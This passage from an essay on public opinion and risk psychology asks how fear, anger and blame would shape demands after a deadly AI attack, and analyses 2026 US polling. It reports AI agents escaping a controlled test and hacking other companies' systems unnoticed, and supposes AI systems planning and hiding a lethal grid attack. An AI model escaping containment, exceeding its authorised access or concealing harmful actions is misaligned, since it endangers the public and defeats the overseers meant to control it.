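| Special surveillance of Arabs and Arab-Americans in the US | 29 | +23 | +1 (not significant) |
| More security checks for Arabs entering the US | 48 | +19 | +11 (not significant) |
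| Tighter visa rules | 85 | +19 | −5 (not significant) |

Huddy and colleagues attribute the opposite signs in the first two rows to the danger of retaliation. People who saw a threat wanted to strike back, while anxious people wanted to avoid anything that might provoke another attack. Surveillance and visa rules put few respondents at personal risk, so anxious people had no reason to oppose them.

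Anxious people also knew less about the crisis, although they watched slightly more television news. People with high anxiety were 17 percentage points less likely than people with low anxiety to answer at least three of four factual questions correctly. The researchers think anxious thoughts interfere with taking in new information. If so, people who anxiously followed months of detailed reporting on how an AI attack happened might learn less from it than calmer people would.

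The survey cannot prove that emotions caused these opinions. Someone who opposed the war might have been anxious because of it, especially since the questions about emotions covered both the attacks and the American response. Huddy and colleagues partly addressed this problem in October 2002, when they questioned the same people again and limited the emotion questions to feelings towards terrorists. More anxious people were still more likely to oppose a war, this time in Iraq.

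In the survey, people who saw a greater threat wanted tougher action. In the experiment, anger raised support for tougher action but lowered estimates of risk. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because survey respondents rated how "concerned" they were instead of estimating a probability. An angry person could answer "very concerned" and mean that the country must do something. The survey did not measure anger, so some of the apparent effect of threat may be an effect of anger. Frightened people were more cautious in both studies.

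### The same emotions after an AI attack

Caution would be harder to define after an AI attack than it was in 2001, when it meant not provoking the enemy. If AI systems had attacked a power grid, switching off similar systems might seem cautious to one person but reckless to another whose hospital depended on them. Fear could raise or reduce support for a shutdown, depending on whether the systems seemed useless or essential.

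The next table extends the findings to four measures. These are predictions, not results.

| Measure | Likely effect of fear | Likely effect of anger |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the kind of system that attacked | More support | More support |
| Stricter safety tests for all AI | Some support, but people may not feel safe | Little effect |
| Prosecution of the developer's executives | Little effect | Much more support |
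| Air strike on a foreign data centre running the systems | Less support | More support |

Fear and anger would both increase support for the first measure, a ban on one kind of system, but would have opposite effects on support for the last, an air strike. Politicians looking for a large majority would therefore have a reason to propose the ban, while an air strike might divide a public that was equally horrified by the attack. Support for the other two measures would depend on how angry people became and with whom.

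### Who would get the blame

Anger usually has a target. In a national field experiment, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff, in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, found that people primed to feel angry named more causes of the September 11 attacks than people primed to feel sad. An angry public might likewise look for several culprits after an AI attack, including the AI systems, the company that developed them, whoever was using them at the time, and the government that had allowed them to run.

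People seem willing to blame machines. Gabriel Lima and colleagues, in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), found that people wanted to punish AI systems and robots for causing harm, even though they did not think the machines had mental states and doubted that punishment would achieve anything. Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024) reports that people blamed an AI more for wrongdoing when they saw it as having a mind. AI systems that had planned an attack, hidden it and discussed it in plain English would seem more like they had minds than a hiring program does.

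Nobody can jail a machine, though, and deleting it may feel more like closing a faulty factory than like justice. The public would probably direct its anger at people instead, but some evidence suggests that this anger could be weaker. In experiments on sex discrimination in hiring, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had, and less inclined to hold the company legally liable, apparently because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. Awad and colleagues had found that people were similarly lenient towards automated cars that make mistakes.

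If people are less outraged at algorithms and their owners because algorithms lack motives, an attack removes much of this excuse, since by definition the systems cause the harm deliberately. People who believed that the AI systems meant to kill would then have no reason to be lenient with them. Their feelings about the developer are harder to predict. The developer could present itself as another victim of its own product, or the public could see it as the company that built and sold a system intent on killing.

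What the developer knew beforehand would probably matter a lot. Sunstein notes that juries punish companies for carefully weighing the costs and benefits of a risk, even though economists would want companies to do so. AI developers publish assessments of the dangers of their own models. After an attack, an assessment in which the company had judged the risk of sabotage to be low and acceptable would show that it had thought about the deaths in advance and gone ahead. Evidence that the attack had been very unlikely would not help the company much, since Sunstein expects jurors to care that the harm happened, not that it was improbable.

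Each target suggests a different demand:

- **The AI systems.** People would want every copy deleted and similar systems banned.
- **The developer.** They would want compensation, prosecutions and perhaps the break-up of the company.
- **A user.** If someone had given the systems access or removed their safeguards, people would want criminal penalties and limits on who can use powerful models.
- **The government.** They would want resignations and a stronger regulator, or a different party in power.

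The facts of the attack would narrow down whom people blame. They would likely blame the developer if the attack came from a company's most advanced model, running in its own data centre. If strangers had modified a freely downloadable model, the blame would more likely fall on the users or whoever released it. If the systems came from a foreign laboratory, people might blame a whole country, and the findings on surveillance and visas suggest that its citizens living abroad would suffer as a result.

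### How alarm turns into a public demand

People's beliefs about how others feel can also affect which measures they support. In *The Role of Perceived Collective Anger and Fear on Policy Support* (Kim, 2010), those who believed that most Americans were angry about September 11 were more likely to support military intervention and policies against immigration, largely because they were angrier themselves. The influence could also run the other way, since angry people may assume that everyone else is angry.

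In 1999, Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described how such influences can build on each other, which they called an availability cascade. A frightening story makes a risk easy to imagine, so it seems more likely and people talk about it. Others with little information of their own take the talk as evidence, and those who have doubts may keep quiet for fear of seeming callous. The risk then comes up even more often, and politicians see what looks like a unanimous public. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), Sunstein complains, among other things, that Slovic's work covers too little of this social side of fear.

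Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a buried chemical dump, is one of Sunstein's main examples. When the local health department published studies showing little evidence of harm, the residents were no calmer. One mother of three sick children burst into tears when she saw the figures. The fear contributed to a national law on abandoned waste sites that, in Sunstein's view, took little account of how likely the sites were to make anyone ill.

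A cascade can also start from very little evidence. Between 4 August and 4 September 2001, a news database recorded 940 references to shark attacks, though there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. New regulations followed. An AI attack that killed people would be a much better reason for alarm, but the same process could influence which remedy was adopted. An easily pictured proposal, such as shutting down a data centre, would spread more easily than one for independent audits.

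### Whether law should follow public fear

Sunstein and Slovic agree on most of the psychology but disagree about what governments should do with it. Sunstein concludes from the research that ordinary people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law will follow the statistics. Slovic argues that people consider more than death counts, including qualities such as choice, fairness and catastrophic potential, and that this "rival rationality" deserves respect. On his view, a good system of regulation should be democratic as well as technical.

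The dispute came up in the US Senate in 1994, at the confirmation hearing of Supreme Court nominee Stephen Breyer, who had argued in his writing for leaving more risk regulation to experts. Senator Joseph Biden told him that Americans knew coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactors did, but still feared reactors more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that better information would change their values.

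The shock experiment is a problem for Slovic's side. The shock is just as painful and unfair at a 1 percent chance as at a 99 percent chance, so concerns about control or fairness cannot explain why people would pay almost the same to avoid either one. Sunstein accepts that people care about things that death counts leave out, such as whether a risk falls mainly on the poor, but he thinks probability neglect explains much of the public's disagreement with experts about dangers such as nuclear power and terrorism.

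To limit the influence of public alarm on the law, he proposes that agencies compare costs with benefits and that courts strike down rules against trivial risks. In 1980, for instance, the Supreme Court suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer was too small to justify regulating a workplace chemical, whereas one in a thousand might be enough. In 1991 a federal court overturned a ban on asbestos products. By the government's figures, banning asbestos roof shingles would have cost $72 million to $106 million per life saved.

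These filters need a probability estimate, and experts don't agree on one for AI attacks. Sunstein makes an exception when nobody can assign a probability. He says it can then be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, it would be sensible for the public to focus on the worst an AI system could do, as long as people also considered the worst outcomes of the remedies. Banning AI could also end badly, for example if hospitals lost systems they relied on or a hostile country kept developing its own, so the rule doesn't automatically favour a ban.

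Sunstein concedes that the experts who would decide which public fears are reasonable have biases of their own. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it, and a public that already blamed those companies would probably not trust their employees to make that decision.

Slovic's defence fits some demands better than others. A demand that developers pay for the damage they cause, or let outsiders inspect their systems, is about fairness and control and doesn't depend much on the odds of another attack, so the defence fits it well. A demand to shut down every AI system depends heavily on those odds and on how much harm the shutdown would do, so Sunstein's objection is stronger against it. Researchers could test this by showing people a range of probabilities for a second attack, side by side, and asking what they would support at each. Support that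 stayed the same at every probability might reflect either principle or neglect of probability, so participants would also need to explain their answers.

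## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 changed what the public asks for

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks on their own) had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company noticed at first. There were also reports of agents breaking into other corporate networks, but no reports of deaths.

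These incidents caused no deaths or large-scale damage, so they were not destructive AI attacks. They still partly test the idea, based on Three Mile Island, that a small accident can cause a large reaction if people take it as a warning about a technology nobody seems to understand. If that idea applies to AI, polls from the following months should show a clear change.

### A small rise in negative views

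The most useful polling series comes from Ipsos, which has asked Americans the same question for Reuters since March 2026: "How would you describe the impact artificial intelligence (AI) is having on society today?" People can answer positive, negative or a mix of the two. Before the incidents became public, 35 percent of respondents answered "negative" in May (Ipsos, 2026) and 34 percent did in June (Ipsos, 2026). The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* gives the figures for August and September.

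| Poll | Negative (%) | Positive (%) | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18 May | 35 | 10 | 1,271 |
| 18–22 June | 34 | 11 | 1,262 |
| August | 36 | – | – |
| Four days to 20 September | 39 | 11 | 1,277 |

The September figure was the highest since the question was first asked in March, so none of the earlier months missing from the table had a higher figure.

The rise from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September is too small to distinguish from chance. Assuming 1,277 people in each poll, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference is about 3.8 points, so the real change could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. Ipsos would need about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point rise.

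The change is slightly clearer when the polls are combined. The negative share averaged 34.5 percent in May and June and 37.5 percent in August and September, a rise of 3 points with a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 5.7 points. Opinion probably got a little worse, although rounding in the published figures adds some uncertainty. The positive share hardly changed, which suggests that most of the new critics had previously seen a mix of good and bad.

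Even a five-point rise would be small compared with the reaction to a lethal attack. On September 11, 2001, the share of Americans worried about becoming victims of terrorism was 34 points higher than in Gallup's poll of April 2000.

### Fear of losing control did not rise

Reuters and Ipsos also repeated a question closer to what the agents did. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that in early October, 62 percent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, about the same share as in August 2025. The October poll included more than 3,500 voters, so it would very likely have detected a large change.

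*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had changed little since March, when an earlier Quinnipiac poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described Americans' views of AI as souring. AI's reputation was therefore already declining before anyone had heard of the escaped agents.

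Voters' answers did change a lot on one question, whether the government should use AI to choose targets for military strikes. The share who thought it should not rose from 49 percent in August 2025 to 57 percent in October 2026, well outside the sampling error. But the United States had been in a military conflict with Iran between the two polls, and 61 percent of Americans told Ipsos in May that they disapproved of the strikes. Voters may have been thinking of that conflict rather than the hacking.

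Most voters already wanted to slow AI down before the incidents of 2026. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that in July 2023, 72 percent of voters preferred to slow the development of AI, and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. That poll came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 55 percent of respondents said a slowdown would be a good thing, and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing. The questions differ too much to show that support for a slowdown fell, but the results don't show a surge in support either.

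Comparing the wrong polls can make it look as if negative views of AI surged. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a mid-October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that 57 percent of Americans considered AI bad for society, 18 points higher than the negative share in September. But another 42 percent called AI good for society, so almost everyone chose a side, while more than half of the people in the May and June polls chose the mixed answer.

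The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, both with the same core questions about AI. The first ran in February and March and the second from 16 June to 19 July. Since the second ended around the time of the first disclosures, a third survey with the same questions could allow a better comparison of opinion before and after them.

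### What people asked for

The autumn polls show which measures people support more clearly than whether that support has changed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in mid-September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late-September poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* gives more results from the AP-NORC poll.

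| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Whether safe development or staying ahead of the world matters more | 73% safe development, 23% staying ahead |
| AP-NORC, September | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
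| AP-NORC, September | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac, September | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, September | What AI companies should do about the pace of development | 47% slow down, 30% stop until they can evaluate safety |
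| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Whether the federal government does enough to regulate AI | About 67% not enough, 22% about right |

In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 percent of Americans wanted to stop or slow down, including 30 percent who wanted to stop. The stop Quinnipiac offered would end once the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated. People can support that and still want AI in the long run, so the 30 percent figure doesn't necessarily contradict the CBS result.

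The 86 percent support for safety standards is more surprising, because people who neglect probability should find standards disappointing. The wording of the question even included the point that standards could slow development. But respondents weren't asked to compare standards with a narrow ban, so the result doesn't show which they would prefer.

People in the AP-NORC poll didn't have to choose between goals either, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. But only about half gave the same importance to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

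The demand closest to a ban was about data centres. In October, 66 percent of Americans opposed building new ones in the country, and 72 percent opposed one in their own community. This opposition probably has little to do with rogue agents. Data centres are noisy and can raise local electricity bills, and in June, 76 percent said that concern about their environmental impact described their views at least somewhat well. Opposition had also risen slightly before the incidents, from 41 percent in May to 45 percent in June, when people could still answer that they neither supported nor opposed construction.

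### Democrats and Republicans

Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans, and more of them wanted the government to act. The table shows the percentage of each party that held each view. The Reuters/Ipsos rows cover only registered voters.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76 | 54 |
| The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 40 | 24 |
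| The federal government doesn't do enough to regulate AI (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 80 | 54 |
| Regulation of AI should be stricter (Reuters/Ipsos) | 80 | 61 |
| The government should limit the building of data centres (Reuters/Ipsos) | 69 | 43 |

Most Republicans wanted more AI regulation even though President Trump opposed slowing AI down. Among Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement, 80 percent approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49 percent of other Republicans.

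Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to the broad aims of human control, protecting workers and innovation. The parties disagreed more about the environment and competition with other countries, which are older political disputes.

Neither party had gained much from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. In the ABC poll two weeks later, the Democrats led 26 percent to 19, but 49 percent trusted neither, about the same as in April.

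The October figures also show that many people want regulation for reasons other than fear of extinction. Among Republicans, 54 percent think the government regulates too little and only 24 percent see a high risk of extinction, so at least 30 percent hold the first view without the second. The same subtraction for Democrats gives at least 40 percent.

### How the answers fit the three positions

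The polls offer little support for the claim that small AI accidents cause large reactions. Answers to the one repeated question about fear of losing control stayed flat, whereas that fear would have risen sharply if AI had followed nuclear power. Fear was high, though. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, so people who think AI is already a dread risk could argue that the incidents merely confirmed what most people believed.

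When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous agents doing so. A summer of news about agents acting without authorisation had apparently not made agents the greater fear.

The preference for slowing down over stopping fits the view that benefits limit fear. So does the finding that 57 percent of respondents said AI was bad for society, while 50 percent said it was good for them personally. But their expectations of benefits were modest. Only 34 percent thought there was a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, and only 20 percent saw a big chance that it would make people more productive.

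Familiarity with AI explains even less. 65 percent of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 or older, even though earlier AP-NORC research found that young adults led in adopting AI. Young people may use AI a lot and still expect it to take the jobs they hoped to get.

Critics who doubt that dread predicts politics can point to the differences between parties and to the many people who want regulation without expecting extinction. Their view best fits the answers about specific policies. But none of these polls measured dread, control and catastrophic potential on the classic scales, so they cannot show how well those ratings would have predicted what people asked for.

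### Other news in the same months

Even the small rise in negative views may not be a reaction to the incidents. In September, the leaders of major AI companies called for slower development and more oversight, and 69 percent of Americans said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that they had followed this news. A researcher at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, publicly resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Another Anthropic scientist put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10 percent.

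The negative share in the polls rose by two points from June to August, after the first disclosures but before the September warnings, and by another three points from August to September. Neither rise is statistically significant, so the polls are not enough to separate the effect of the incidents from that of the warnings, but they give no reason to credit the whole rise to the incidents. The two may also have worked together, since an executive who asks for a slowdown is more convincing after his company has lost control of its agents.

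Worry about jobs is an older influence on what the public asks for. In August 2025, Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reported that 71 percent of Americans were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. In June 2026, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) found that 53 percent feared for their own job or that of someone they lived with. By October, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74 percent for competition from foreign workers and 60 percent for illegal immigration. People with these worries have reason to want a slowdown even if AI agents never hack anything.

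All the autumn polls also took place during the campaign for the 3 November midterm elections, in which candidates from both parties called for a pause in building data centres. Campaigns give people arguments and slogans, and it is hard to tell from a poll whether an answer reflects these or fear. The Democrats won a sweeping victory, and NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reports that shares in AI-related companies fell sharply afterwards. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost 9.3 percent as investors worried about closer scrutiny of data centres.

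In Ipsos's June poll, 19 percent of Americans named the economy, unemployment and jobs as the country's most important problem. AI was not among the 14 problems in the results, and answers outside those categories totaled 5 percent. The election could still change AI policy, but mainly because voters were unhappy about other things, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a vote on AI.

### Jobs, children and extinction

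In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, messages about extinction did worse than messages about jobs and children in every demographic group. News about rogue agents may have had so little effect on people for the same reasons.

The paper's explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and find it hard to care about a danger that resembles nothing in their own lives. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the widely publicised extinction warnings of 2023. They rose in late August 2025, when many news stories linked chatbots to suicides, including a teenager's, a loss any parent can imagine.

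The study comes from organisations that want to mobilise the public, and being interested in a message is very different from joining a campaign or changing a vote. The search figures also don't show why people searched. But the October poll for ABC found a similar pattern, in which 65 percent saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs and 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction.

The AP-NORC results fit less well, because Americans rated human control about as important as protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed about the poll said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up the *Terminator* films, in which robots try to kill everybody. He seemed to connect the two fears, and a poll that makes people choose between them may exaggerate the difference.

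### Why incidents without deaths are a weak guide

The agents broke into computer systems, and people have heard about such break-ins for decades. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, more than for any other reported risk. But most people have lived through news of stolen passwords and leaked customer records without changing their lives much, and they could easily see the summer's incidents as more of the same. They would find it much harder to see an engineered virus that way.

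The public also learned of the incidents only after they had happened. During the accident at Three Mile Island, people feared an explosion that might still come, but nobody was waiting to see what OpenAI's agents would do next. The escape happened during a test, and OpenAI itself disclosed it, which gave people some reason to think the problem was under control.

An attack that killed people would produce funerals, photographs and relatives demanding an explanation. It would give people a reason to be angry and someone to blame, which a break-in at a technology company hardly does. Even the mildest disaster in the experiments on fear and death tolls killed ten people, so they did not test reactions to events that kill nobody. The hypothetical grid attack, which kills a dozen people, might therefore cause a much stronger reaction than the incidents of 2026 did, although the two could be technically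 similar.

*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion even though such a war had never happened. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, this was because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. A deadly attack would give warnings about AI a similar basis in experience.

After such an attack, answers to the questions pollsters now ask might not change much. With 86 percent already supporting safety standards, support can rise by at most 14 points. The share of people who put AI ahead of the economy or health care could change far more, and so could what people would give up to be safer. Pollsters who ask only whether people support regulation could miss most of the reaction.
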